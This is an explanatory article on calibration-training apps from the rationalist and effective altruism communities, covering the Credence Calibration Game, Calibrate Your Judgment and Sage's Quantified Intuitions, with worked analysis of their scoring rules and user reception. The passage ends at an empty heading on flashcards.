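# Calibration training apps in the rationalist and effective altruism communities

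## What is calibration, and how did the Credence Calibration Game train it?

Calibration training is practice in judging how sure to be. A person answers factual questions, states how likely each answer is to be right, and then compares those percentages with how often the answers were right. Since 2012, members of two overlapping communities, rationalists and effective altruists, have built apps for this. Rationalists, who gather around the web forum LessWrong, study how people reason and try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Both groups like to put numbers on their beliefs, which is only useful if the numbers are accurate. Their apps include the Credence Calibration Game (2012), Calibrate Your Judgment (2018) and Quantified Intuitions (2022).

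A credence is the number a person attaches to a belief. Andrew Critch, one of the makers of the 2012 game, defines it in the essay *Credence* by a choice between bets. Being 90% sure that Joe is at the party means, roughly, that you would rather bet on Joe being there than on a roulette wheel where 89% of the slots win, but would choose the wheel if 91% of them won. The definition doesn't depend on the size of the stake, so a rich gambler and a cautious student can mean the same thing by 90%.

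Calibration is how closely your credences match how often you are right. You are well calibrated if the things you call 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time, and likewise for your other percentages. If they turn out true less often, you are overconfident, and if more often, underconfident. Critch mentions experiments in which people who were 99% sure were right only 40% of the time. *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst 2021) gives a milder example, in which only 60% of the opinions that people hold with 80% confidence are true. It notes that such gaps appear under certain conditions, and questions when they show irrationality.

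Calibration alone is a weak standard. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 100 two-choice questions and each get 70 right. Ana says 70% every time. Ben says 90% on 50 questions, of which he gets 45 right, and 50% on the other 50, of which he gets 25 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's credences are much more useful because they help separate right answers from wrong ones, a quality called resolution. Carl flips a coin for every answer and always says 50%. He is right about half the time, so he is perfectly calibrated too, but we learn nothing from his answers. LessWrong users noticed the same loophole in *Looking for information on scoring calibration*, where they pointed out that anyone who cares only about a calibration score on a true/false test can put 50% on everything.

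The usual remedy is a scoring rule, a formula that turns a credence and the true answer into points. A scoring rule is proper if you can expect the most points by reporting what you really believe. A good rule should give Carl no points and Ben more points than Ana, and the rule in the Credence Calibration Game does both.

### The game

Critch, Alexei Andreev and Zachary Alethia made the game in spring 2012 as a project for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches reasoning techniques. Critch co-founded CFAR that year with Anna Salamon, Julia Galef and Valentine Smith, according to the EA Forum (2022). The makers' page, *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, describes the game as "a very crude implementation of the concept".

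The Credence Calibration Game shows the player a question with two possible answers. The player clicks one at a credence of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 99%, and the game scores the answer immediately. Every so often it also displays a bar graph of the share of right answers at each credence, where a well-calibrated player's bars rise along the diagonal. In *Play Along with Rationality Camp at Home!* on Patheos, one early player wrote that the bars at 70% and 80% looked terrible, partly because so few answers fell there that any error skewed the results. The same camp also used a sister program, the Updating Game, in which players gave a range of years or amounts that they were 95% sure contained the true one.

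The makers collected ranked lists, such as rich people and their net worths, and had the program draw pairs from them and ask, for example, which of two people was richer. They did this because they worried that hand-picked questions would be tricky, as in many trivia games, and that players would start guessing at the question-writer's psychology. For the same reason, they stated in the question that both people came from the list of the ten richest. Otherwise, a player who saw Bill Gates next to an unfamiliar name might jump to 90% confidence that Gates was richer.

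Pairs also avoid a problem with true/false questions. Most random statements about the world are false. For example, a randomly chosen person was probably not born in a randomly chosen country. A quiz in which half the statements are true might therefore train people to believe statements too readily. But when asked which of two things is bigger, a person can naturally start at 50/50 and adjust from there.

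The makers deliberately included many hard questions so that players would face subjects they felt they knew nothing about and find out whether that was true. Players often know more than they think. Someone who cannot name a single United States postmaster general can still ask which of two names sounds more old-fashioned. One LessWrong user estimated that this trick works about 60% of the time, but found that comparing the names of two sports teams didn't help. Without some hard questions, players would have no honest reason to use the lower confidence buttons.

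### The score

In *Information scoring*, Critch uses a party game to explain where the points come from. A host draws one of twelve names from a hat, and the guests want to know whether the winner is a Canadian man. Three of the twelve are Canadian men, so everyone starts with a credence of 25% that the winner is one, which happens to be true. The host whispers to one guest that the winner is a man. That leaves six names and raises the guest's credence in the truth to 50%. Doubling it counts as one bit of information. Another guest hears that the winner is a man and is not Frank, which leaves five names and a credence of 60%. This guest is log2(0.6 ÷ 0.5) = 0.26 bits ahead of the first.

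The game measures every answer in this way, against an imaginary person who gives each option 50%, and counts in hundredths of a bit:

score = 100 × log2(credence given to the true answer ÷ 0.5)

If you click 80% and are right, you assigned 80% to the correct answer, so you score 100 × log2(1.6), or 68 points. If you are wrong, you assigned the correct answer only 20%, so you score 100 × log2(0.4), or −132 points. Clicking 50% always scores zero.

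The rule is proper, and it takes one line of calculus to see why. If your real belief is p and you report r, your expected score is 100 × [p log2(2r) + (1 − p) log2(2(1 − r))]. Its slope in r is proportional to p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative above it. So honesty gives the highest expected score at every level of belief. The makers illustrate this with a player who knows enough geography to be right 70% of the time:

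| Credence reported | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average points when right 70% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +26 | −32 | 9 |
| 70% | +49 | −74 | 12 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 | 8 |
| 90% | +85 | −232 | −10 |
| 99% | +99 | −564 | −100 |

The best report is 70%. Reporting 60% or 80% instead loses only three or four points, but at 90% the player does worse than someone who answers 50% to every question, and at 99% the score is far worse. In the earlier example, Ana would average 12 points a question, Ben about 27 and Carl zero. The score therefore depends on knowledge as well as calibration, as the makers intended. It measures how informative your credences would be to somebody else.

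Choosing 99% instead of 90% gains a player 14 more points if the answer is right and loses 332 more if it is wrong, so 99% is the better choice only for someone who is more than 96% sure. A player who is 95% sure should click 90%. When the game came out, one player asked why there was no button in between.

### Were the alternatives worse?

The makers compare their rule with three others, and their verdicts need some correction.

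A scoring rule could award 10 points for each step above 50% if the answer is right and deduct 10 if it is wrong, with 49 points gained or lost at 99%. The game's makers correctly point out that the best strategy would then be to always say 99% for whichever answer looks slightly more likely. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, a player who is more than 50% sure of an answer expects to gain points, and expects to gain the most by stating the highest confidence allowed.

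They next double the penalty, so that each step gains 10 or loses 20, and 99% gains 49 or loses 98. The best strategy is then to answer only 50% or 99%, which is much more dishonest than the "very slightly dishonest" strategy they describe. The rule is still linear, so if a report puts g points at stake, a player with belief p expects gp − 2g(1 − p), or g(3p − 2). When p is below two thirds, this is negative for every report except 50%, so the player should say 50%. When p is above two thirds, it is positive and grows with g, so the player should say 99%. Someone who is 70% sure expects 2 points for saying 70% and almost 5 for saying 99%. The four buttons in the middle would never be the best choice, and the graph would be useless as a record of players' beliefs.

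The remaining alternative is 2,500 minus the squared error, which awards 2,100 points for a right answer at 80% and deducts 3,900 for a wrong one. The makers acknowledge that this rule is proper but complain that it would not penalize a wrong answer at 99.999% heavily enough to discourage unjustified certainty. A LessWrong user objected that, because the rule is proper, its penalty is exactly large enough that someone who is 99.998% sure would not want to say 99.999%.

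The objection is sound as far as it goes, but I would not call the makers' remark empty, because the arithmetic supports them on the size of the incentive. Every proper rule gives the best expected score to an honest report, but proper rules differ in how much they penalize a dishonest one. Suppose a player is 99% sure and says 99.999%. Under squared error, the exaggeration lowers the expected score by about 1 point out of 2,401, too little to notice. Under the makers' logarithmic rule, it lowers the score by about 8.5 points out of 92. The squared-error penalty also stops at 7,500 points, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit. The game caps answers at 99%, but the difference also matters at lower confidence levels. A player who is 90% sure and says 99% loses about 5% of the expected score under squared error and 39% under the logarithmic rule. Whether such steep penalties teach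 well is a separate question, and *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) proposes a "Practical" rule that users should find more intuitive.

The makers also considered dropping formulas and letting players choose between bets, as in the definition of credence, with points for the bets they won. They decided against it because the luck of the bets would add noise to an already noisy score, and they suspected (though they were "not 99% sure") that this would slow learning.

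### What the practice is supposed to change

On the game's page, Critch explains why practice at guessing about postmasters might help with other subjects. The explanation starts from an old objection to putting probabilities on single events. Barack Obama would run for president in 2012 only once, so it is unclear what a 70% chance of victory could mean. Critch accepts that only a series of credences can be well or badly calibrated, but the events in the series may all be different. The same person makes each prediction and relies on the same inner signs to judge how far to trust a guess. For example, you might be right 80% of the time when you say 70% and feel nervous, but only 40% of the time when you say 70% and feel relaxed. Practice could teach you to translate these feelings into better numbers. Since the same feelings turn up in every subject, Critch saw "some hope" that practice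 on one kind of question would improve calibration on others, and invited social scientists to test this.

A blog post from the same circles, *The Simulation Calibration Formulation* (2015), describes the process similarly: after enough rounds, the sensation that used to mean 80% comes to feel like 60%. But the post doubts that this is the best place to begin, and prefers imaginary bets. Suppose you have given a range of years that you are 90% sure contains some event, and you can choose to win $1,000 either if the range is right or if a dial lands on a slice covering 90% of its face. If you prefer the dial, your range is too narrow for 90%, and if you prefer the range, it is too wide. The post suggests playing the Credence Game with such a bet before each answer, ignoring the score until the comparison becomes easy. This is a sensible idea, since the player has to look at the feeling itself,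 but the writer had not tested it.

### Who used it, and what they thought

CFAR used the game in its workshops, and Saul Perlmutter, John Campbell and Robert MacCoun used it in "Sense, Sensibility, and Science", their course at the University of California, Berkeley. Perlmutter, who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in physics, told Kiran, Qian and Krishnapura (2022), in *Science and Society*, that the course grew out of dismay that people were debating practical matters like the debt ceiling as if they were religious disputes. He dated the first course to 2014. The San Francisco Chronicle, in an extract on the UCLA Faculty Association's *Balanced Approach* (2026), dates it to 2013 and reports that Harvard and the University of Chicago now teach the course too. Neither account mentions the game, so its role in the course today is unclear. In the comments on the LessWrong post *List of Probability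 Calibration Exercises*, one teacher reports having used the game in a course on practical decision theory, and another user had made an Android version.

The liveliest record of the game's reception is a LessWrong thread that Critch opened, under the name Academian, to announce its FAQ. The forum's listing for November 2012 dates the thread to 26 November and shows 57 comments (LessWrong 2012). Players were mostly pleased but had many complaints, including that the game's name was inconsistent. It was called the Credence Game on Critch's website, the Calibration Game in Apple's app store and the Confidence Game in the app itself.

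Players criticized the questions more than anything else. Those outside the United States got many questions about American sports, and one British player often could not tell which sport a question was about. Others did not want to learn about postmasters general or boxing champions, and the questions began to repeat fairly soon. The game also had bugs. One Mac user could not find a way to quit, and a quick double click on "Continue" could count as an answer to the next question. Another player lost points on a question about whether *Cleopatra* or *Spider-Man 3* had cost more to make, because the game marked the cheaper film as correct even though it showed both films' costs.

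One player got the first six answers at 70% wrong, then improved so fast that they became suspicious and concluded that their real aim had become to even out the bars on the graph. Another player had noticed the same thing. If your bar at 70% is too high, you can lower it by choosing 70% on a question you know nothing about. This makes the graph look better but loses you about 12 points on average. As with Carl's coin, proper scoring discourages this only if players care about their score.

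Another player, the one from Britain, posted results after 200 answers:

| Credence | Number of answers | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 33 | 54% |
| 60% | 107 | 59% |
| 70% | 40 | 75% |
| 80% and 90% together | 9 | 88% |
| 99% | 11 | 100% |

The results don't really support the player's own diagnosis of consistent underconfidence. The player got about 130 answers right. A perfectly calibrated person who gave the same credences would expect about 127, and luck alone would commonly move the total by six or seven in either direction. The player went on to 400 answers with much the same percentages, but that is still too few to tell whether the player was underconfident. A comment on *List of Probability Calibration Exercises* makes the same point about a single bar, because someone with perfect calibration who gives 25 answers at 70% could easily get 60% or 80% of them right. Players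 who adjust their credences in response to the bars may therefore be correcting errors they don't have.

The average score, 12.6 points, is more informative. By the game's table, the 11 answers at 99% earned 1,089 points, over two fifths of the total, while the 107 answers at 60% earned only about 230. So most of this player's practice was at confidence levels where a correct answer earned few points, and hardly any was at 80% or 90%.

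Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, gave the game to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They used a small and a large version of both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which are now old models. Each model answered test questions with a stated confidence, then played the game with running feedback on its score and on whether it was overconfident. It then took the test again, without retraining, with a summary of its results in the prompt. The average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in all eight combinations of model and test, by 5 to 13 percentage points, compared with about 2 points at most when the researchers asked a model to check its own answer. Large gaps remained, though, and the small Qwen model's gap on a hard multiple-choice test only fell from 64 points to 51. Accuracy also fell in six of the eight combinations, by 1 to 4 points. The researchers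 also tried a version with equal gains and losses, under which a player should always claim 99%. It too narrowed the gap in every combination, in two of them by more than the proper rule did, which makes it doubtful that the scoring caused the improvement. Being told "You are currently overconfident" may have been enough, but the researchers didn't test that message without the game.

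## How does Calibrate Your Judgment work, and why does it score answers differently?

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, commissioned Calibrate Your Judgment because its staff were already spending money based on their probability estimates. They had given one criminal justice campaign a 20% chance of success, for example, and a certain technology a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, gives these examples and announces that the organization had hired developers to build a training app for its staff that the public could also use. The idea was at least seven months old by then. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Philip Tetlock, March 8, 2016* (2016), Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments,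 thought such software could be valuable.

The evidence behind the decision was encouraging but limited. Muehlhauser had attended a webinar by Hubbard Decision Research, a firm that trains people in calibration, and watched two newcomers start out grossly overconfident and reach perfect calibration on the last set of questions. The firm's founder, Doug Hubbard, reported that 80% of more than 1,000 trainees became perfectly calibrated on trivia within a few hours. Hubbard also cited a controlled but not randomized trial in which the training predicted success at real forecasts. Muehlhauser also cited a 2004 review of studies that found short-term and long-term gains, and the example of Royal Dutch Shell's geologists, who reportedly learned to forecast well which sites would produce oil. Two people's results on one set of questions could owe a lot to luck, and Hubbard was describing the firm's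 own product. Still, a simple app was inexpensive enough to be worth trying if a few hours of practice could improve every later grant decision.

Open Philanthropy hired Spark Wave, a company led by Spencer Greenberg, to develop the app in mid-2016, and the work took longer than anyone had planned. Greenberg released the scoring paper, *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, in August 2018, and the app followed in December. Muir (2019) announced on 16 October 2019 that people could use the app on Clearer Thinking, Greenberg's website of free reasoning tools. In *Reflections on the Development of "Calibrate Your Judgment"*, Muehlhauser (2018) admits that the project was never a priority for either organization and often stalled for weeks at a time.

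### What the player does

The app has thousands of questions in two formats. In a choice question, you give an answer and your credence that it is right. You might mark a statement true or false, pick from a list, or type a word or number, such as the number of stars on New Zealand's flag. Some questions let you pick two of five options and ask how likely one of them is to be right. You never have to divide your credence among all the possible answers, which would be impractical when the answer is a typed word. In an interval question, you give a range that should contain the true number with a stated probability, such as 90%.

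The questions cover trivia, politics, simple math and scatter plots, where you judge a correlation by eye. After each answer the app shows a score. It also shows your average over time and a calibration curve, which plots how often you were right at each credence.

The developers had hoped a computer could generate most of the questions, as it can with math problems and scatter plots. But in testing they decided that real-world questions were more engaging, so they licensed thousands of trivia questions. Muehlhauser concedes that most of these were too easy or too hard for most users. By licensing trivia, the developers also gave up the ranked lists meant to keep players of the Credence Calibration Game from second-guessing the question-writer.

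### What Greenberg wanted from a score

*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* treats properness as one of several desirable features of a scoring rule. Greenberg mainly wants players to know within seconds whether they did well. He argues by analogy with animal training, where a dog rewarded an hour after a trick may never connect the two. Similarly, a player who has to work out whether −0.36 is a good result gets the reward late, in a sense. Greenberg calls this speculation. An experiment cited in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that feedback with Greenberg's rule for choice questions did not improve calibration.

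Greenberg used user tests to list what people expect of a score. They expect to gain points only when they are right and lose points only when they are wrong. A pure guess should earn zero, which also gives them a way to skip a question. There should be a limit to what one answer can gain or lose, since otherwise one very bad answer can make the rest of the game pointless. A tiny change in a credence should make only a tiny change in the score. People should also get the best score on average by reporting their true credences.

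The standard proper scoring rules fail some of these tests. Under the usual quadratic rule, a player gains points on a two-option question by giving the right answer a credence of about 29% or more. So someone who is 70% sure of the wrong answer still gains a few points, which is confusing to see on a screen. The plain logarithmic score never rises above zero, and a player who gives a wrong answer at 100% loses infinitely many points.

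### Scoring a choice

Greenberg's remedy for choice questions, the "Practical" rule, starts from any proper rule and shifts and stretches it. The app uses the logarithmic version. Let p be your credence and g the chance of being right by pure guessing, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. Then:

score if right = k × ln(p ÷ g)

score if wrong = k × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − g))

where k = 10 ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ g)

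The app caps credences at 99% and sets the multiplier k so that the maximum score on a question is 10 points. On a two-option question, k is about 14.6. If you say 80% and are right, you score 14.6 × ln(1.6), or 6.9 points. If you are wrong, you score 14.6 × ln(0.4), or −13.4. On a four-option question, k is about 7.3, so a credence of 70% earns 7.5 points if you are right and loses 6.7 if you are wrong.

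| Credence | Two options: right | Two options: wrong | Four options: right | Four options: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | +5.0 | −2.9 |
| 70% | +4.9 | −7.5 | +7.5 | −6.7 |
| 80% | +6.9 | −13.4 | +8.5 | −9.6 |
| 90% | +8.6 | −23.6 | +9.3 | −14.6 |
| 99% | +10 | −57.3 | +10 | −31.4 |

The rule is still proper. It takes the plain logarithmic score, subtracts one fixed amount when you are right and another when you are wrong, then multiplies the result by a positive constant. Neither amount depends on the credence you report, so reporting your true credence still gives you the highest expected score. The one exception is when you are more than 99% sure, because you have to report 99%.

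The two subtractions differ only when a question has more than two options. With four options, someone guessing at random gives their answer 25% and gets a plain score of ln(0.25) if it is right and ln(0.75) if it is wrong, so subtracting the same number from both can't bring both to zero. With two options, both scores are ln(0.5), so on true/false questions the new app's score is just the CFAR game's score divided by about 9.9.

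The scoring also keeps the steep penalty for misplaced certainty. One wrong answer at 99% on a true/false question loses 57 points, which cancels nearly six perfect answers. In his paper, Greenberg warns that huge losses might make players too timid about high credences. The cap keeps the loss finite, though it is still large. Greenberg gives two further reasons for the cap: people can't intuitively grasp the differences between very small probabilities, and nobody would play long enough to learn what a one-in-a-thousand chance feels like.

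### Scoring a range

Ranges are much harder to score. Muehlhauser reports that the developers expected to adapt a proper scoring rule easily but found the problem was "to some degree unsolved".

Proper rules for ranges do exist. The simplest takes off one point for each unit of width, plus a penalty for each unit by which the range misses the truth. The penalty is 20 points for a 90% range and 4 points for a 50% range. If you are choosing the last year of a 90% range, adding a year loses you one point for certain and saves you 20 if the true date is later still. Adding it therefore raises your expected score as long as you think there is more than a 5% chance that the date is later. The same reasoning applies to the first year, so you do best by leaving a 5% chance on each side and the 90% you were asked for in the middle.

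But this rule violates nearly every item on Greenberg's list. Whatever the constants, a range that contains the truth can still earn a negative score, and the score is the same whether the truth is at the edge of the range or in the center. Players who admit their ignorance by giving a very wide range get a large penalty, and there is no limit to how large it can be.

Greenberg therefore wrote two new rules. The Distance rule is for numbers whose rough size is obvious, such as dates. If the range contains the truth, the score is

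10 × closeness ÷ (1 + width ÷ 100)

where closeness is 1 if the truth is in the middle of the range and falls to 0 at either edge. (For a range from L to U and a true value x, it is 4(U − x)(x − L) ÷ (U − L)².) If the range misses, you lose points in proportion to the distance, five times as fast for a 90% range as for a 50% range, plus a small amount that depends on the width. The app first adds 0.4 to each end, so that an answer exactly on the edge earns something, and it never takes away more than 57.3 points, the most that a true/false question can cost. By this formula, a player who dates an event to between 1900 and 1950 would score as follows:

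| True year | Asked for a 50% range | Asked for a 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1925 | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| 1940 | +4.3 | +4.3 |
| 1950 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1960 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| 2000 | −2.2 | −10.1 |

The Order of Magnitude rule is for numbers whose rough size is the hard part, such as how many stars the Milky Way has. It has the same form but measures width and error by ratio, so a range ten times too high scores as badly as one ten times too low. Missing by a factor of 100 counts like missing a date by 100 years. The widening is also by ratio, and it is large here. The app lowers the bottom by 40% and raises the top by 40%, so 10 to 100 becomes 6 to 140. If the true number is 7, the formula in the paper awards about 1.1 points even though the original range missed it, which breaks Greenberg's rule that only right answers should gain points.

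### The price of giving up properness

Greenberg acknowledges that neither of these rules is proper. The answer with the best expected score can be far from the honest one, and he doesn't say how far.

Suppose you are certain that a treaty dates from between 1800 and 1900, and every year in that century seems equally likely to you. An honest 90% range covers 90 years and an honest 50% range covers 50. Now consider a range centered on 1850 that covers the whole century or more, and let v be its width in centuries. It can't miss, and averaging the Distance score over the 100 years gives

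expected score = 10 × (1 − 1 ÷ (3v²)) ÷ (1 + v)

This is highest when v is about 1.24, so your best range is about 124 years wide, roughly 1788 to 1912, even though you have already ruled out 24 of those years. It scores 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.1 for the honest 90% range and 1.9 for the honest 50% range.

The rule has this effect because you score no points if the correct year falls at the edge of your range. The best range therefore extends well past every year that might be right, even if it includes impossible ones. The probability the app asks for affects only the penalty for a miss, so it doesn't matter once a miss is impossible. The 124-year range is the best answer whether the app asks for 50% or 90%. Even someone who has narrowed the date to one decade does best with a range of about two decades.

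A player trying to maximize points could therefore learn to give the same very wide range at every level of confidence. Their 50% ranges would contain the answer nearly every time, and the calibration curve would show this severe underconfidence even as their score rose. Beginners would probably benefit at first, because most people's ranges are too narrow and the rule rewards wider ones. But it keeps rewarding wider ranges after players are well calibrated, and it doesn't teach them the difference between 50% and 90% confidence. Muir suggests making ten estimates at 90% confidence and checking whether nine of the ranges contain the answer. I think players should do this and ignore the points on interval questions.

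Greenberg argues that the app exists to teach, and that a confusing score teaches badly even if it is mathematically pure. The technical argument is that in the known family of proper rules for ranges, one function sets the penalties for both a wider range and a miss. A designer can't soften one penalty without softening the other, and so can't satisfy the list. Greenberg notes that nobody had shown whether this family includes every proper rule, so a better one may exist.

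This is a reasonable defense of the aims, since most players won't do the calculus and an app can't train people who give up on it in confusion. But the defense relies on user tests for which the paper gives no numbers, and the Distance rule weakens an important part of the app, the interval questions. Muehlhauser writes that these seemed the most engaging and perhaps also the best for learning, since they let people practice one confidence level at a time. Under the Distance rule, the level hardly matters to someone playing for points. Muehlhauser's wish list for a better app includes large user tests to find out which scoring rules teach fastest "without being gameable", questions about current events, forecasts of future events, and a tutorial that responds to the player's results.

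### Reception and use

The first reactions were positive. In *New web app for calibration training funded by the Open Philanthropy Project*, Hillebrandt (2018), who had tried an offline version, told the EA Forum that "some very smart people" considered this the most valuable four hours of rationality training one can do. One commenter nearly agreed, at least for people new to the practice, but complained that many questions were vague. The commenter's invented example asked by how much England outscored France in 1982, without naming a sport or competition. The commenter still couldn't tell what some of the real questions meant after seeing the answers. Another user replied that vague questions might be good practice for subjects you know very little about, and claimed to be somewhat better calibrated about European football than before.

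That reply is only partly right. The app is meant to train people to judge how sure they are of facts. Working out what a question-writer had in mind is a different skill that grantmakers don't need. Open Philanthropy evidently agreed with the complaint, because in an update dated 23 April it announced the removal of hundreds of badly formed or confusing interval questions.

The most detailed account from a user is Olli Järviniemi's *Takeaways from calibration training* (2023). Järviniemi answered about 250 questions on this app and as many on Quantified Intuitions, and was right on 75% of 63 answers given at 80% and 56% of 101 answers given at 60%. A perfectly calibrated person would often get results this far off by chance. There are no comparable figures from before the practice, so the results don't show how much it helped. Järviniemi found the immediate feedback crucial, which fits Greenberg's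 hunch about speed, but felt less well calibrated after each switch to a new kind of question. Of ten everyday events that Järviniemi called two-thirds likely, only three happened. Credences above 90% also remained difficult, and Järviniemi suspected that one reason was the dread of being wrong at 95%.

Effective altruist organizations did a lot to spread the app. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, put it on its website and, according to its show notes, told podcast listeners that it would teach them to tell their "70 percents" from their "80 percents". The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, the syllabus of an eight-session course, asks participants to use the app for 30 minutes before the session on the long-term future. It repeats, word for word, a sentence from Clearer Thinking's announcement saying that "various studies" show quick improvement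 from this kind of training. Neither passage names any of the studies.

The app has outlived many of its rivals. *Calibration* (Ravid, gustaf and colleagues), a wiki page last updated in April 2025, lists it among the working exercises and names seven others that are dead or no longer maintained. Luise Woehlke (2026), who made a newer calibration game, recommended it as "excellent" in January, and Clearer Thinking's *Calibrate Your Judgment* page still offered it free in May. Clearer Thinking doesn't seem to have published a user count for it. *In case you missed it, here is our most popular content* (Scaldini, 2025) reports that over 330,000 people completed at least one of the site's tools in 2025, but Calibrate Your Judgment is not among the three that people have completed most often.

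## What did Sage's Quantified Intuitions and later tools change?

Quantified Intuitions, a training website from the nonprofit Sage, replaced general trivia with numbers that effective altruists use in their arguments. Eli Lifland, Aaron Ho and Misha Yagudin founded Sage in early 2022 with money from the FTX Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. They originally planned to build a forecasting platform and pay a team to forecast questions that mattered to important research. In the launch post, *Quantified Intuitions* (2022), Sage admits that the pilot "didn't go that well". The team struggled to write questions about AI governance that addressed the real disagreements and would have clear answers later, and the best forecasters had little time. Lifland had come to doubt that crowd forecasting could help much with AI alignment, and stepped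 down to advise part-time. Ho then wrote most of the software for two training tools in a few months, and Sage launched the site on 20 September 2022.

Sage wanted people to use numbers instead of words like "likely" and "plausible", which different readers interpret differently. One reader noticed that the launch post called this problem "likely to get worse". Sage had seen the phrase while proofreading and left it in as an example. Being comfortable with numbers is a more modest aim than calibration, but it lets people check their estimates for overconfidence, which is hard to do with a word like "plausible".

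### The calibration game

The site's calibration game has only interval questions, such as what percentage of the world's population the 1918 flu killed. You choose a confidence level (e.g. 90%), enter the lower and upper ends of your range while a timer runs, and then see how you did. Each question appears only once. The launch post doesn't give the formula for the points, so counting hits, as Muir suggested for the earlier app, is a safer guide than the points here too.

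Hauke Hillebrandt, who had posted about Open Philanthropy's app on the EA Forum in 2018, found the new game addictive and played it for a few hours. Hillebrandt always chose 90% and entered only powers of ten, such as 1% to 10% for the flu question, which made the game fast. Misses were rare but enormous, so they were memorable and showed Hillebrandt which scientific subjects to study.

This helps you find gaps in your knowledge, but it is a poor way to practice calibration. If your 90% ranges almost always contain the answer, they are too wide, and a player who enjoys the rare big misses has no reason to narrow them. Hillebrandt also asked for 95% and 99% levels, which would suit such wide ranges better, but high levels give very little feedback. If your 99% ranges contain the answer only 95% of the time, you still have a 36% chance of answering 20 questions without a miss, and you would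 probably think you were doing well.

Many of the first questions came from the flashcard set "Some key numbers that (almost) every EA should know". Sage later split the questions into decks by topic and added "The World, then and now", which covers the past 200 years and uses charts from the statistics site Our World in Data. At launch, Sage acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's app had more variety, but hoped its readers would find Sage's questions more interesting.

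Using specialized questions instead of generic trivia was probably a good choice for this audience. LessWrong's *List of Probability Calibration Exercises* reports that most such tests used generic trivia about subjects like sports and celebrities, and suggests that specialized questions might be a good area to work on. If you know nothing about a subject, you can only spread your credence evenly, so a quiz full of such questions teaches you little. A specialized deck also teaches facts that its players might use. But players run out of questions sooner, and the deck tests memory rather than calibration for anyone who has already memorized the flashcards. *AI Calibration Training*, a later drill by another developer, is even narrower. Players give 90% ranges for facts about AI, such as costs and benchmark results, and earn extra points for narrow ranges that contain the answer.

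### Forecasting the past

Trivia questions cover only a small part of what forecasters do. In *Introducing Pastcasting* (2022), Sage lists skills that calibration training leaves out, including finding comparable past cases, extending trends and deciding which news sources to trust. Users can practice these skills on forecasting websites, but they can wait months for a result. Pastcasting, the other tool on the site at launch, avoids the wait by using old questions from two such websites, Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. The outcomes are already public, but the player doesn't know them.

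You forecast as if from a past date and can search for information published before it. The search tool filters results by date, then looks for old copies of the pages in the Internet Archive, because a website may have added the outcome to an old page. The second step is slow, so some players skip it. You then enter a probability and learn the result immediately.

The score compares you with the people who forecast the question at the time. If you gave the true outcome a probability of p and the crowd gave it c, your score is the logarithm of p ÷ c. This is the Credence Calibration Game's formula with a real crowd in place of the imaginary person who always says 50%. In that game's units, if the crowd says 60% and you say 80%, you gain 42 points if the event happened and lose 100 if it didn't. Matching the crowd earns zero. The rule is proper because your answer can't change the crowd's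 number. A score above zero over many questions means you did better than the crowd, a comparison most trivia games don't offer.

Pastcasting players are supposed to skip any question whose outcome they know. In a comment on its LessWrong page, *Sage Future*, Sage acknowledges that it relies on players' honor and can't fully prevent cheating. Partial knowledge is a harder problem, because even honest players may not notice it. One LessWrong reviewer sometimes knew that an event had happened after the question's deadline, which distorted their starting guess. They also found it hard to search for the right information and weren't sure that Pastcasting helped more than ordinary forecasting. Another reviewer thought it looked like the right way to improve quickly, but had barely used it and wanted to hear from someone who had. On the LessWrong copy of *Quantified Intuitions*, a player complained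 of dull questions about film prizes and suggested letting users rate questions.

The term "pastcasting" is now also used for testing AI forecasters. FutureSearch, which enters a bot in forecasting tournaments, also has AI agents forecast old questions using a reconstruction of the information available at the time. The company can't rerun last quarter's questions from a live tournament with an older version of its bot, because the news and the rival bots keep changing.

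### Working out an answer

In February 2023 Sage added the Estimation Game, a monthly set of ten questions such as how many piano tuners there are in New York. *Announcing the first monthly Estimation Game* (2023) invites people to play alone or in teams, for 10 to 40 minutes, and compare their scores on a global leaderboard. Few players will have an intuition for the number of piano tuners, so they have to build an estimate from quantities they can guess.

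New York has about 3.4 million households. If one in 20 has a piano and tunes it once a year, that makes 170,000 tunings, enough work for 170 piano tuners who each do 1,000 a year. It is harder to decide how wide a range to put around 170. Suppose you are 90% sure that each of your three guesses (pianos per household, tunings per piano and tunings per tuner) is right to within a factor of two. If all three are off by that much in the same direction, the answer could be anywhere from about 20 to 1,360. But independent errors tend to cancel out, so a 90% range is closer to 50 to 560. People will give ranges that are much too wide if they combine the worst cases, and too narrow if they forget one of the uncertainties. Trivia questions offer little practice at this, though people who estimate costs or benefits at work need it all the time.

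Sage designed the game so that local groups could run it as a ready-made event. For example, *Estimation Game social*, by the organizer lynn, offered an evening for teams of two or three, with questions on biosecurity, animal welfare and AI as well as general knowledge. Team play is sociable and probably teaches people new ways to estimate, but a team's score is weak evidence of any one member's calibration.

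Players liked the first game, but one objected to a question about prime-numbered zip codes in California because people outside the United States may not know how many digits a zip code has. Players of the Credence Calibration Game had made a similar complaint about American sports a decade earlier. Another user objected to signing in with a Google account and offered to give up a place on the leaderboard to avoid it. Sage asked whether the obstacle was the account or sharing an email address. A third user replied that a site asking Google for people's details should have a clear privacy policy, and doubted that it needed their real names.

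### Calibration on flashcards

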